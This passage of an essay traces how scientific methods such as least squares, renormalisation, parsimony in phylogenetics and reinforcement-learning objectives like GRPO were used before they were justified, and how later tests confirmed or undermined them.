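If three measurements give 0, 0 and 3, their mean is 1 and the errors from it are −1, −1 and 2. Raising the estimate slightly makes the third measurement more probable and the other two less probable. If the mean is the most probable value, these effects must balance, so the logarithm of the probability must fall twice as fast at an error of 2 as at an error of 1. With measurements of 0, 0, 0 and 4, the same reasoning shows that it must fall three times as fast at an error of 3. If the logarithm always falls at a rate proportional to the size of the error, it falls in proportion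 to the square of the error, which gives the bell-shaped curve now called the normal distribution.

If errors follow the normal curve, the logarithm of the joint probability of the observations is a constant minus a multiple of the sum of their squared errors. Maximising this probability therefore means minimising that sum, even with several unknowns.

Critics have called this circular because Gauss justified normal errors by taking the mean as the most probable value, and the mean is the most probable value because errors are normal. Magnus (2021), in *Gauss on least-squares and maximum-likelihood estimation*, defends Gauss against Stigler's description of the argument as a "logical aberration". Magnus shows that the derivation is valid when there is one unknown, the measurements take only two different values (as in the examples above), and the best estimate is the mean. Gauss knew that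 this wasn't a general proof and said only that it made normal errors a reasonable assumption.

Magnus seems right about the logic, since deriving one statement from another isn't circular. The argument would become circular if someone then cited the normal curve as independent support for the mean. Gauss extended an accepted practice by giving astronomers who already trusted the mean for one unknown a reason to use least squares for six. In Feigl's terms, this was a validation, and it was only as strong as their trust in the mean.

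### Laplace and many small errors

Pierre-Simon Laplace offered a better reason in 1810. He had found that the sum of many independent errors approximately follows the normal curve, almost regardless of how the individual errors are distributed. For example, suppose each error is either +1 or −1, with equal chances. The distribution of a single error looks nothing like the normal curve, but the average of 100 such errors is within 0.2 of zero about 96 per cent of the time, close to what the normal curve predicts.

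An estimate that combines many observations has a roughly normal error, even if the errors of the individual observations are not normal. Laplace wanted the estimate with the smallest average absolute error. When the errors of the estimates are normal, this is the one whose error has the smallest spread, which is the least-squares estimate. Laplace therefore no longer needed the axiom about the mean to justify least squares.

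But he needed a great many observations, and astronomers often had few. His argument also fails for some kinds of error, as Siméon Denis Poisson pointed out in the 1820s. For example, if a lamp one metre from an endless straight wall flashes towards it in random directions, half of the flashes land within a metre of the nearest point on the wall, but a few land extremely far away. The average position of a thousand flashes is no more likely to be within a metre of that point than a single flash is, because one distant flash can outweigh all the others. *The Method of Least Squares*, an online guide to the historical proofs, notes this exception, now named after Augustin-Louis Cauchy.

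### Gauss's second proof

Gauss became dissatisfied with his derivation because it depended on a particular law of error. In 1823 he instead looked for the estimate with the smallest variance, meaning the smallest average squared error, among all estimates that are weighted sums of the observations and correct on average.

For measurements of a single quantity, the weights have to add up to 1. Suppose the errors are independent and have an average squared size of 4. With four measurements and equal weights of 0.25, the variance of the estimate is 4 × (4 × 0.25²) = 1. With weights of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, it is 1.12. Equal weights always give the smallest variance, and the resulting estimate is the mean. Gauss proved that least squares is also the best choice with several unknowns. His proof assumes nothing about the shape of the error curve and works for a few observations as well as for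 thousands.

Some critics accused Gauss of begging the question, since he judged estimates by their squared error and then concluded that people should minimise squares. Gauss admitted that he made this choice partly for convenience. According to Sheynin, Gauss called the square the simplest suitable measure and said he could have used any other even power.

The criticism is only partly fair, because Legendre and Gauss squared different quantities. Legendre's method minimises the squared residuals, which an astronomer can calculate from her data. Gauss's variance is the expected squared distance between the estimate and the true value, which she can't observe. Gauss proved that, under his conditions, the squared residuals are a good proxy, because minimising them gives the smallest variance of any linear unbiased estimate. He did not prove that she should minimise the expected squared error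 rather than, say, the expected absolute error.

He also showed, without assuming normal errors, that at least 89 per cent of errors are smaller than twice the square root of the variance if the error curve has a single peak at zero. If the errors are normal, the figure is 95 per cent.

Most users ignored the better proof, which was very hard to read. Sheynin says that ordinary statisticians still didn't know it in the mid-twentieth century. Textbooks went on teaching the 1809 derivation, even though its author had given it up and Friedrich Bessel had published examples of non-normal errors in 1838. Others kept producing their own proofs. James Ivory alone published at least three in the 1820s, one of which compared errors to forces in equilibrium. By 1877 Mansfield Merriman could list 408 writings on least squares.

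### One bad measurement

Suppose a fifth person measures the table from the earlier example and writes down 60. The measurements are now 9, 10, 10, 11 and 60. The mean rises from 10 to 20, although nobody got a result near 20. The median, which is the middle value, stays at 10.

Least squares gives 20 because one square is so large. If the estimate is 10, the residual of the last measurement is 50, which contributes 2,500 to the total of 2,502. If the estimate is 20, that residual falls to 40 and its square to 1,600. The other four squares rise from a total of 2 to 402, but the overall total falls to 2,002. Adding the sizes of the residuals without squaring them gives 52 for an estimate of 10 and 80 for an estimate of 20, and minimising that sum gives the median, 10. Minimising the largest residual gives 34.5, halfway between 9 and 60. Here one error doubles the least squares estimate, although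 Legendre hoped that squaring would keep extreme errors from dominating.

Gauss's proof of 1823 doesn't rule out the median, because the median isn't a weighted sum with fixed weights. Suppose nine out of ten errors come from a normal curve with a variance of 1, and the tenth from one with a variance of 100. Gauss's conditions hold, so the mean has the smallest variance of any weighted sum that is right on average. In large samples, however, the mean's variance is nearly six times the median's. If all the errors come from a single normal curve, the median's variance is about 57 per cent larger than the mean's.

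Deciding whether to discard the 60 requires some knowledge of how the measurements came about. Gauss warned in an 1827 letter that discarding measurements was always doubtful without many observations and a sound knowledge of the subject. The other four people found the table to be much shorter than six metres, so the 60 is probably a slip. But if the five numbers were repair bills for five houses, in thousands of pounds, the 60 might be correct. A landlord who budgeted for five bills at the median would set aside 50,000 pounds and owe 100,000, so the mean is the right number for her purpose.

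### Checks that did not depend on the principle

Users of all three principles could check their results in other ways. Physicists could calculate the path of a ball from Newton's laws, or watch it. Someone who had found a temperature for a plate could check directly that it was harmonic and matched the edge, and Schwarz's method showed that solutions existed without assuming a minimum. Astronomers could look for a comet where the fitted orbit said it would be. These checks made it reasonable to keep using the principles while their foundations were in doubt. They did not support Maupertuis's theology, or the later belief that all errors obey a single universal law.

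The sound proofs that came later covered less than the original claims. The action has to be stationary but need not be a minimum, and the usual principle leaves out most systems with friction. Dirichlet's principle needs a suitable region and boundary values for which *D* can be finite. Unless the errors are normal, least squares is the best method only among weighted sums that are right on average. The proofs confirmed most of the old results, but they also showed where conclusions had to be narrower and where past success could mislead.

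Not knowing these limits did much more harm in some cases than in others. Calling the action "least" seldom spoiled a calculation, because physicists derive the equations of motion by requiring only that the action be stationary, not that it be a minimum. With least squares, failing to meet the neglected condition can change the answer, and ordinary users are likely to encounter gross errors, which are common in real data.

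## Theories used without an agreed foundation, and methods that failed

Mathematicians eventually found sound proofs for least squares and Dirichlet's principle, and physicists worked out when the action is really least. But tools that are used first are not always justified later. Physicists still argue about the foundations of some of their most successful theories, and other methods that once seemed to work turned out to give wrong answers.

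### Renormalisation

Quantum electrodynamics is the theory of how light and electrically charged matter interact. Physicists use it to calculate quantities by adding a series of corrections to a first estimate. In the 1930s they found that many of the corrections were infinite. For example, the energy in an electron's field adds to the electron's mass, and this addition grows without limit as we include contributions from shorter and shorter distances.

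In the late 1940s Richard Feynman, Julian Schwinger, Sin-Itiro Tomonaga and Freeman Dyson developed a way round the problem, called renormalisation. Physicists first ignore everything that happens below some tiny distance, the cutoff, so that every correction is finite. The equations contain a "bare" mass, but experiments can only measure the bare mass and its correction together. So physicists set the total equal to the electron's measured mass, 0.511 MeV/c², and rewrite the other formulas in terms of it. They do the same with the electron's charge, then let the cutoff shrink to zero.

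If the cutoff is a million times shorter than the electron's length scale (about 4 × 10⁻¹³ metres), the first correction is about 5 per cent of the mass, so the bare mass has to be about 0.49 MeV. If it is a trillion times shorter, the correction is about 10 per cent and the bare mass is about 0.46 MeV. The correction grows without limit as the cutoff shrinks, and the bare mass changes to keep the measured mass at 0.511 MeV.

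A charged wire shows how a theory can still make useful predictions despite this. If the wire is infinitely long, adding up the contributions of its parts gives an infinite voltage at every point near it. If we cut the wire off 100 metres away on either side, the voltage, in suitable units, is 10.60 at one metre from the wire and 9.21 at two metres. If we cut it off at 10 kilometres instead, the voltages are 19.81 and 18.42. The difference is 1.39 both times, so someone who has measured the voltage at one metre can predict it at two metres without knowing how long the wire is. Similarly, physicists who know an electron's mass and charge can predict its other properties without knowing the cutoff.

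Paul Dirac's equation of 1928 makes the electron's magnetic moment, its strength as a tiny magnet, exactly 1 in suitable units. Schwinger calculated in 1948 that the first correction adds 0.00116141. The second subtracts 0.00000177 and the third adds about 0.00000001, which gives 1.00115965. In 2023 Gerald Gabrielse's group measured 1.00115965218059, with an uncertainty only in the last two digits. The full calculation agrees with the measurement to about one part in a trillion. The calculation depends on a separate measurement of the strength of the electric force, and the two best measurements, which used caesium and rubidium atoms, differ slightly. Physicists can't make the test much stricter until they resolve that discrepancy.

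Dirac was unhappy with renormalisation. He said in 1975 that sensible mathematics means neglecting a quantity when it is small, not "because it is infinitely great and you do not want it". Feynman had shared a Nobel Prize for this work, but in his book *QED* (1985) he called renormalisation "a dippy process" and suspected that it was not mathematically legitimate. Berkeley had made much the same complaint about Newton's vanishing *o*.

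In the early 1970s Kenneth Wilson reinterpreted the cutoff as the shortest distance a theory describes, with unknown physics below it. He worked out how the numbers in the theory have to change when someone moves the cutoff and averages over the finer detail. Most of that detail affects larger scales only through a few measurable numbers, such as the mass and the charge. The remaining effect typically shrinks with the square of the distance, so if unknown physics begins at a thousandth of the distance under study, ignoring it causes an error of about one part in a million. Similarly, an engineer calculating the flow of water through a pipe needs the water's density and viscosity but not the positions of its molecules.

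Wilson's account avoids subtracting infinities because the cutoff never reaches zero. It explains why the older calculations worked, but it treats quantum electrodynamics as only an extremely good approximation above some distance, which may be wrong at shorter distances. Mathematicians have not constructed an exact version of the theory that holds at all distances, and many doubt that they can. Dyson argued in 1952 that the theory's series of corrections probably diverges, like some of Heaviside's series, so adding enough terms would eventually make the answer worse.

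For more than twenty years, physicists used a procedure that they had no good explanation for and that two of its most distinguished users distrusted. I think they were right to keep using it, because anyone could compare its results with laboratory measurements of a magnet, and a wrong prediction would have been obvious.

### Averages over imaginary systems

Nobody objects to the calculations in statistical mechanics, but people have long disagreed about what they mean. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, far too many to follow. Josiah Willard Gibbs suggested imagining a vast collection of copies of the gas, called an ensemble. The copies differ only in the positions and speeds of their molecules, and a probability distribution describes how common each state is. The physicist averages a quantity, such as pressure, over the ensemble and takes the result as the value that a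 measurement on the real gas will give. Frigg and Werndl (2018), in *Can Somebody Please Say What Gibbsian Statistical Mechanics Says?*, call this rule the averaging principle.

Suppose a box holds four molecules, each equally likely to be in the left or the right half. There are 16 possible arrangements, and the average number of molecules on the left is 2, but only 6 arrangements have exactly 2 on the left. If the box holds 10²⁰ molecules, the share on the left is almost certain to be within a billionth of one half. A single measurement on a large system will therefore usually be very close to the average, if the probabilities are right.

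The principle has given physicists a huge number of values that agree with experiment. But Frigg and Werndl consulted about thirty textbooks and found that the writers disagreed about its status. One calls it the primary assumption of statistical mechanics, another says that nobody has proved it in general, and some don't discuss the matter. Gibbs accepted it only for certain situations. Frigg and Werndl object that the calculations are about an imaginary collection, so until someone settles when and why the principle holds, it is unclear what the theory implies about a real gas.

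The usual textbook defence starts from the fact that measuring takes time. Molecules move so fast that even a quick measurement supposedly records an average over a practically infinite time. In an ergodic system, the average over infinite time equals the average over the collection for almost every starting state. So if the gas is ergodic, the measured value has to equal Gibbs's average.

Frigg and Werndl list several faults in this argument. A measurement can take time without its result being an average over that time. An average over a finite time can differ greatly from one over infinite time. Many systems are also not ergodic. For instance, a ball that bounces straight up and down between floor and ceiling never reaches the rest of the room. I think the most damaging fault is that an average over infinite time cannot change, so if instruments recorded such averages, nobody would see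 a gas settle into equilibrium.

The principle can also fail outright for a single object. Wallace (2024), in *What Gibbsian Statistical Mechanics Says*, explains that when a magnet is heated until it loses its magnetism and then cools, the theory gives its field a definite strength but a random direction. Over the whole collection the directions cancel and the average field is zero, although every piece is a magnet and keeps its direction once it has one. Frigg and Werndl mention other models in which large departures from the average are more likely than small ones, and conclude that physicists have to check the principle case by case.

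Wallace agrees that the defence based on time fails, but he thinks Frigg and Werndl's question has a simple answer, which is that Gibbs's theory only gives probabilities for the states of a real system. Frigg and Werndl think this is too little to support thermodynamics, the older theory of heat and work, because they take thermodynamics to describe individual systems. Wallace replies that physicists now interpret thermodynamics statistically too. On his reading, thermodynamic energies are averages, and the law of large numbers explains why a big system's energy is almost always close to the average.

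His best evidence comes from experiments on very small systems, such as single strands of DNA. In 1997 Christopher Jarzynski proved a formula relating the work *W* done on a system to the change Δ*F* in its free energy. If both are measured in units of the typical thermal energy, the average of *e*⁻ᵂ over many trials equals *e* to the power −Δ*F*. Suppose the free energy doesn't change and half the trials take 2 units of work each. By the formula, the other half, if they are all alike, must give back 0.62 units each. The average work is then 0.69 units, so the second law of thermodynamics holds on average even though half the trials break it. Physicists who test such formulas clearly don't think the second law applies to every trial.

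Wallace's reading makes the theory's content clear, at least as most physicists use it, but he doesn't claim that it explains why the probabilities are right. They are right only if real systems settle into the states the theory describes, which Wallace acknowledges is notoriously hard to prove. For a century, he says, physicists have given rough arguments for expecting this and then carried on as if it were true. They have made real progress on the problem in the past thirty years, mostly for quantum systems. Even without a proof, they can find out whether a particular gas has settled by measuring it.

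### The error curve as a law about people

The success of least squares encouraged some scientists to claim much more for the bell-shaped curve of errors. Campolo quotes the mathematician Joseph Fourier, who in 1819 called it a "preexistent element of universal order". During this period of enthusiasm, Quetelet likened the average person to the true position of a star.

The analogy fails because an astronomer who measures a star a hundred times is trying to find one position, whereas an army that measures a hundred recruits is recording the heights of a hundred different people, so a short recruit is not an error. The philosopher Ian Hacking, whom Campolo also quotes, thinks averages like Quetelet's came to seem real because people could apply the same formulas to them.

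The close fit of the curve to body measurements was poor evidence for an ideal type. Height depends on many small influences, so Laplace's result about many small errors applies to it too, and heights would follow the curve even if there were no ideal height. Measuring every recruit twice would have been a better test. Two measurements of one man might differ by half a centimetre, while men's heights typically differ from the average by about seven centimetres, so nearly all of the spread is real variation.

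The idea appealed partly for political reasons. After the French Revolution, a law describing order beneath society's apparent chaos reassured liberals who hoped that society could govern itself. The law lost its authority as Francis Galton and Karl Pearson in heredity, Wilhelm Lexis in population statistics and Gustav Fechner in psychology found data that followed other curves. The historian Theodore Porter thinks the main achievement of nineteenth-century statistics was to reinterpret the curve as a law of genuine variation. Stigler is more forgiving towards Quetelet and thinks later critics underestimate how hard it was to apply statistics to society at all.

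This episode did not discredit least squares. Astronomers could keep using it to fit orbits because their results had never depended on Quetelet's interpretation.

### How counting the fewest changes misled biologists

Biologists infer how species are related by comparing their traits or their DNA. From the mid-1960s, many of them used parsimony methods, which choose the evolutionary tree that needs the fewest changes to explain the data. This seemed cautious, since it avoids assuming changes for which there is no evidence. Felsenstein (1978) proved in *Cases in which Parsimony or Compatibility Methods Will be Positively Misleading* that these methods can converge on the wrong tree, in which case collecting more traits makes a biologist more confident in a false answer.

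Suppose the true tree has two pairs of closely related species, A with B and C with D, connected by a middle branch. Each trait is either 0 or 1. If A and B have one state and C and D have the other, the true tree requires only one change, on the middle branch, while any other tree requires two, so the trait counts in favour of the true tree. If A and C share one state and B and D share the other, the trait counts in favour of a false tree that pairs A with C.

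Now suppose A and C evolved quickly, so that a trait has a 40 per cent chance of changing on the branch leading to each of them and a 10 per cent chance on each of the other three branches. The true tree is supported mainly by changes on the middle branch, which have a 10 per cent chance of occurring. The false tree is supported mainly by changes in both A and C, which have a 16 per cent chance (0.4 × 0.4). Because a trait has only two states, changing in both makes A and C alike by coincidence, and a biologist who counts changes will mistake this for common inheritance.

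Across every combination, about 68 traits in 1,000 favour the true tree, 124 favour the tree that pairs A with C, and 52 favour the third possible tree. A biologist with 20 traits might get the right answer by luck, but with 10,000 she would almost certainly get the wrong one.

If the fast branches have a probability *P* of change and the others *Q*, parsimony fails in this example when *P*² is greater than *Q*(1 − *Q*). The threshold for *P* is 0.3 when *Q* is 0.1, and about 0.1 when *Q* is 0.01. So the method can fail even when changes are rare on every branch, as long as the rates are unequal enough.

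Another biologist, Farris, had shown in 1973 that parsimony gives a maximum likelihood estimate. This seemed to justify the method, since such estimates normally get closer to the truth as data accumulate. The proof was valid, but it gave no assurance about the tree alone, because Farris was estimating the tree together with the traits of many ancestors. Every extra trait adds more unknowns, so the data never outgrow them and the usual guarantee doesn't apply.

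Felsenstein acknowledged that his model assumed all traits evolve independently at the same rates, which is hardly ever true, and that some readers might find the conditions for failure so extreme that they would take his result as support for parsimony. But he thought that pointing to the model's flaws was no defence of parsimony, and that biologists should consider their methods "guilty until proven innocent".

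Later work mostly supported his suspicion. According to *Heterotachy and long-branch attraction in phylogenetics*, fast-evolving species have repeatedly misled biologists working with real data, and parsimony is the most vulnerable method. *Tracing evolutionary links between species* (2014) describes maximum likelihood and Bayesian methods, which rely on an explicit model of evolution, as the methods of choice. *Long Branch Effects Distort Maximum Likelihood Phylogenies in Simulations* reports that maximum likelihood also produced errors, even when the researchers had selected the correct model. Many biologists were still using parsimony in 2017, when *On the statistical inconsistency of Maximum Parsimony for k-tuple-site data* appeared.

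Cancer researchers use the mutations in single cells to reconstruct how a tumour grew. Because sequencing introduces errors, they often choose the evolutionary tree that requires the fewest corrections to the data. Satas, Myers and Shah (2026), in *Statistical Inconsistency of Error-correction Objectives for Perfect Phylogenies*, say that as far as they know nobody had systematically tested the assumption behind this method. They prove that, whatever the error rates, the method favours a wrong tree in some cases.

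The reason is that a wrong tree can sometimes explain a mistake as if it were real. Suppose all four cells A, B, C and D carry a mutation, but the machine misses it in D. A tree with a branch leading to exactly A, B and C explains the faulty data without corrections, while a tree that pairs A with B and C with D needs one. The second tree has the advantage when the machine misses the mutation only in A and B, but that is less likely. If the machine misses 10 per cent of mutations, the chance of this is 0.8 per cent, compared with 7.3 per cent for missing the mutation only in D. Errors of this kind therefore favour the first tree even when the second is the true one.

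In simulations with realistic error rates, Satas and colleagues found that, in some settings, a wrong tree scored better than the true one more than half the time. Few laboratories use the simple version of the method analysed in the study, but most keep its basic structure, so the problem probably affects them too.

### The Italian geometers

From about 1885 to 1935, a group of mathematicians centred on Rome studied the surfaces that polynomial equations define. *Objectivity and Rigor in Classical Italian Algebraic Geometry* (De Toffoli and Fontanari, 2024) calls their classification of these surfaces into a few broad types a historic breakthrough. Guido Castelnuovo's standards of proof were as high as those in most of mathematics. Federigo Enriques accepted looser arguments, but many of his claims turned out to be correct. After Francesco Severi became the group's leader in about 1930,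 standards fell further and some published results were false.

In 1946, Severi claimed to prove a limit on how many nodes, a kind of sharp point, a surface can have. His formula correctly gives 16 for equations of degree 4 and 31 for degree 5. For degree 6 it gives 52, but mathematicians have since found a surface with 65. Someone who had tested the formula only on degrees 4 and 5 would have had good reason to trust it.

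Enriques and Severi also argued in print from 1921 to 1949 over whether various proofs of one important theorem were correct, a dispute the mathematician David Mumford called an "endless and depressing controversy". Henri Poincaré had proved the theorem by other methods in 1910, but according to Mumford nobody had a purely algebraic proof until 1960.

Mathematicians usually settle such questions faster. *Recalcitrant Disagreement in Mathematics* (De Toffoli and Fontanari, 2023) contrasts this dispute with Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map. Other mathematicians accepted the proof for eleven years, until Percy Heawood pointed out a gap, and then nobody defended it. Kempe had written out enough steps for Heawood to show exactly where the argument failed. When an argument leaves too much to experts' intuition, critics can't pinpoint a failure in this way, and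 the disagreement can last for decades.

Brigaglia's *The Creation and Persistence of National Schools* opens with a passage arguing that the first explorers of a new field are entitled to take a good deal for granted, and that strict rigour at that stage would do great harm. The Italians' classification of surfaces supports this view, since later mathematicians rebuilt it on new foundations in the 1950s and 1960s and found it essentially sound. But the same freedom produced Severi's mistakes, and other mathematicians could not tell the good results from the bad until they had redone much of the work.

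### What the failures had in common

In each of these failures, people judged results by a standard that came from the method itself. Biologists treated the tree with the fewest changes as the best, and Quetelet treated a good fit to the error curve as evidence of a type. Gathering more traits or measuring more recruits only made them more confident. Severi's readers often had little to judge his results by except his reputation and arguments they couldn't fully follow.

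Researchers could have tested these methods on cases where they knew the answer. Felsenstein did this when he started from a known tree and calculated which tree parsimony would choose, and Satas and colleagues did the same for tumours. Neither test required a complete theory of evolution or cancer. Biologists could have run Felsenstein's in 1965, although the right test is much easier to think of after someone else has found the fault.

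A method could work before anyone could properly explain it, as renormalisation did in 1950. Biologists who relied on Farris's result discovered that a proof did not guarantee a method was safe.

### Why famous cases can't give a success rate

People remember methods that worked, because they still use them, and forget most of those that didn't. Counting known successes, such as renormalisation and Heaviside's operators, against known failures, such as parsimony and Severi's formula, would therefore overstate how often methods adopted without a justification succeed. Suppose scientists adopt 100 such methods and 20 turn out well. If historians write about 16 of the successes and 4 of the 80 failures, someone who reads all 20 histories will conclude that such methods succeed 80 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 20 per cent.

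Later mathematicians add to the effect, since they rarely look for the foundations of a method that nobody uses any more. That is why many abandoned tricks lack a rigorous theory like the one Dirac's delta function has. The bias can also go in the opposite direction, because collections of famous mistakes leave out the loose arguments that caused no trouble. Parsimony, for example, is well known among philosophers of science partly because it failed.

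The number of methods that seem to have succeeded also depends on when someone counts. Parsimony would have looked like a success in 1977, and in 2025 so would the methods for reconstructing tumours. Some methods that people trust today probably have faults that nobody has looked for.

The individual cases are still informative despite the selection. Felsenstein's theorem shows that more data can strengthen a wrong conclusion, and it would show this even if parsimony were the only method that had ever failed. Renormalisation shows that physicists can make extremely accurate predictions decades before they understand why a procedure works. Neither case shows how common such outcomes are.

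To find that out, a historian would have to choose the methods before knowing how they turned out. She could take every new method of inferring evolutionary trees published in a few journals between 1965 and 1975, including those nobody used again, and follow each for the same number of years. She would also need to count claims separately, because least squares succeeded as a way of fitting orbits but the error curve failed as a law about human types. And she would need a comparison group of methods that had an accepted justification from the start. Some of those failed too, and if they failed about as often as the others, demanding a justification first would have prevented few mistakes.

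## Whether better results show what an objective means

Developers often name an objective after what they hope it achieves, then treat good results as evidence that the name is right. Researchers can test this by changing the supposed cause of the results and checking whether the results change too. Such tests have often shown that the usual explanation was incomplete or wrong, even though the training worked.

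### Summaries that were supposed to carry information

An early example comes from programs that learn, without labels, to summarise photographs as short lists of numbers. A good summary lets a later program learn to recognise objects such as cats from a few labelled examples. In the late 2010s, several teams got promising results by maximising mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. If a summary identifies which of eight equally likely photographs it came from, it carries three bits of information about the photograph, because three yes-or-no questions can pick one out of eight.

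Mutual information is very hard to calculate for real photographs, so the teams maximised a lower bound on it. In one common method, the network is given part of a photograph and picks another part of the same photograph from many candidates. With 1,024 candidates, even perfect choices give a lower bound of only 10 bits, however much information the parts share. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, found that the existing bounds were either strongly biased or very noisy when the mutual information was large.

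If the information made the summaries useful, a tighter bound should have produced better ones. Tschannen and colleagues reported in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (2019) that it could produce worse ones. They suggested that the training may instead have helped by placing summaries of similar photographs close together and those of different ones far apart. Mutual information doesn't measure this arrangement. Scrambling every summary with a reversible code would leave the mutual information unchanged, but a simple program could no longer find the cats.

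The existing summaries were as useful as before. But anyone who believed the original explanation would have tried to improve them by tightening the bound, which might have made them worse.

### What GRPO maximises

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement-learning method that the Chinese company DeepSeek published in 2024. DeepSeek used it to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that reasons at length before answering, and many others have since adopted it for problems whose answers a program can check.

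For each question, the model writes a group of answers, perhaps 16. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores vary. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer gets a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one a weight of −0.58. The update makes answers with positive weights more probable and the others less probable. If all 16 answers are correct, or all are wrong, every weight is zero and the question has no effect on the update.

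REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, uses the scores without dividing them. Designers usually defend adjustments such as GRPO's division by saying that they make the updates less noisy. Davis and Recht (2025) show in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that the division also changes what the procedure maximises.

Let *p* be the model's chance of answering a question correctly. A REINFORCE update follows the gradient of *p* on average, so REINFORCE maximises the average chance of a correct answer. GRPO in effect divides this gradient by the standard deviation of the scores in a group, which is close to √(*p*(1 − *p*)) when the group is large. The result is approximately the gradient of 2 arcsin √*p*, so GRPO approximately maximises the average of arcsin √*p* over the questions.

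In rejection sampling, engineers discard the model's wrong answers and train it on the correct ones as if people had written them. Averaging over only the correct answers divides the gradient of *p*, the probability of a correct answer, by *p* itself. The result is the gradient of log *p*, so this method comes close to maximising log *p*.

On any single question, all three quantities rise whenever *p* rises, but they differ in how much a gain on one question is worth compared with a gain on another. The table gives the value of a small gain in *p*, relative to the same gain on a question the model solves half the time.

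| Method | What it maximises | Solved 1% of the time, large groups | Solved 1% of the time, groups of 16 | Solved 99% of the time, large groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | *p* | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | roughly arcsin √*p* | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Rejection sampling | roughly log *p* | 50 | 7 | 0.5 |

The weights are smaller in groups of 16 because a model that solves a question 1 per cent of the time has an 85 per cent chance of getting all 16 answers wrong, and then it learns nothing from the question.

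Suppose an update could either raise the model's chance on a hard question from 1 to 5 per cent or raise its chance on an easier one from 50 to 60 per cent. The second change adds more correct answers and is better under REINFORCE. The first is better under GRPO, because it raises the arcsine by 0.125, compared with 0.101 for the second. The gap is much wider under the logarithm, where the increases are 1.61 and 0.18. It is therefore slightly wrong to say that GRPO trains a model to answer as many questions correctly as possible.

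A larger weight doesn't necessarily make the model learn the hard question faster, because changing the parameters usually moves *p* very little when *p* is close to 0 or 1. In a toy model where each question has its own adjustable number, that number moves about one twenty-fifth as fast when *p* is 1 per cent as when it is 50 per cent under REINFORCE, and one fifth as fast under GRPO. It moves faster only under the logarithm, at about twice the speed. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) simulates 6,000 such questions, with starting difficulties taken from a real set of mathematics problems. Under GRPO, 17.0 per cent of the total updating went to questions that the model solved less than 10 per cent or more than 90 per cent of the time.

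### Whether the choice matters

Davis and Recht ask why the arcsine should be a good scale and answer, "we're not sure." They see no reason to prefer any other scale to *p* itself. They also argue that the choice of scale would not change the best result for a model flexible enough to answer every question correctly, since the objective is highest on any of these scales when the model is always right. The scale could still affect how training reaches that result. They compare the choice to choosing between two standard classification losses, which give similar results when there is enough data.

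The argument is sound, but developers don't have such models. *SPEED-RL* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2025) tested two small mathematics models on 1,000 training questions, with 50 attempts at each. One model failed every attempt on 34 per cent of the questions, and the other did so on 25.8 per cent. These figures are provisional because the preprint carries a notice that its authors are investigating a problem with it. But if a model has limited capacity and training time, improving on some questions can mean improving less on others, and the scale partly determines which ones.

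No scale helps with a question that the model never solves. Davis and Recht point out that training on correct answers can't begin if neither the model nor the engineer can produce one. Zhang and colleagues would skip questions that the model nearly always gets wrong or nearly always gets right, because the estimated gradient for them is mostly noise.

### The case for the logarithm

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues instead that hard questions should count for much more. When engineers train a network on labelled photographs, they maximise the logarithm of the probability of the right label. They can't do this directly when a model reasons before answering, because the model samples its words at random and the gradient can't pass through that sampling. On this view, reinforcement learning became standard only as a way round that obstacle, and engineers should approximate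 the logarithm as closely as they can.

The argument uses the series

log *p* = −(1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)²/2 − (1 − *p*)³/3 − …

The first term contains the chance that one attempt fails, the second contains the chance that two attempts both fail, and so on. REINFORCE maximises only the first term. If the model makes 16 attempts and the engineer averages over the correct ones, the update on average follows the first 16 terms. Extra attempts therefore bring the objective closer to the logarithm, whereas under REINFORCE they only reduce the noise.

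The proposed method, MaxRL, divides by the group's average score instead of its standard deviation, which changes one line of code. With 4 correct answers out of 16, the weights become 3 for correct answers and −1 for incorrect ones.

The first experiment used photographs, because the exact logarithm is available there for comparison. With enough attempts per photograph, MaxRL closely matched ordinary training on the logarithm, while REINFORCE made almost no progress from its low starting point. Next, a small model learned to solve a million different mazes. MaxRL did better with 4 attempts per maze than a standard version of REINFORCE with 128, and better with 16 than GRPO with 128.

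On a fixed set of school mathematics problems, the other methods peaked after about 10 passes through the data. MaxRL was slower at first but overtook them at about 30 passes and kept improving until training stopped at 50. The largest test used two language models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on about 50,000 mathematics problems. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on all four benchmarks. With a perfect checker to pick out correct answers, the models trained with GRPO needed 2.3 to 19.2 times as many attempts as those trained with MaxRL.

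These results are good reasons to try MaxRL on problems that a program can check. They also support part of the explanation, because the researchers observed the larger updates on hard questions that the theory predicts. They are weaker evidence that the logarithm is the right objective. The largest test used 16 attempts per question, so a question solved 1 per cent of the time counted about 7 times as much as one solved half the time, whereas the logarithm would make it count 50 times as much. Some other scale that favours hard questions might have done equally well.

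Davis and Recht also doubt that the logarithm has its usual justification here. In ordinary maximum likelihood, one observes a result and looks for the parameters that make it most probable. If a maze has several valid routes, nobody has observed the model's "true" route. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* treats success itself as the observation, which is consistent but relies on an analogy with labelled photographs. In Feigl's terms, the experiments vindicate the method for the tasks tested, but the attempted validation remains open to dispute.

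### Why the answers grew longer

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers became longer during training as its scores rose. Many people took this as a sign that the model was learning to reflect and check its work. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a less impressive cause that could explain some of the increase.

GRPO's published formula divides each answer's effect by its length. If two wrong answers each have a weight of −0.58, the penalty per token is 0.0058 for an answer of 100 tokens and 0.00058 for one of 1,000 tokens. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones, and it favours short correct answers over long ones.

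Liu and colleagues removed the divisions by length and by the standard deviation from GRPO, and called the result Dr. GRPO, for "done right". They compared it with GRPO on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Under GRPO, the answers kept getting longer even when the reward was rising more slowly. Dr. GRPO largely prevented this and made wrong answers much shorter, without making the model less accurate. Length and reward still rose together under both methods, so GRPO's formula doesn't explain all of the growth in length.

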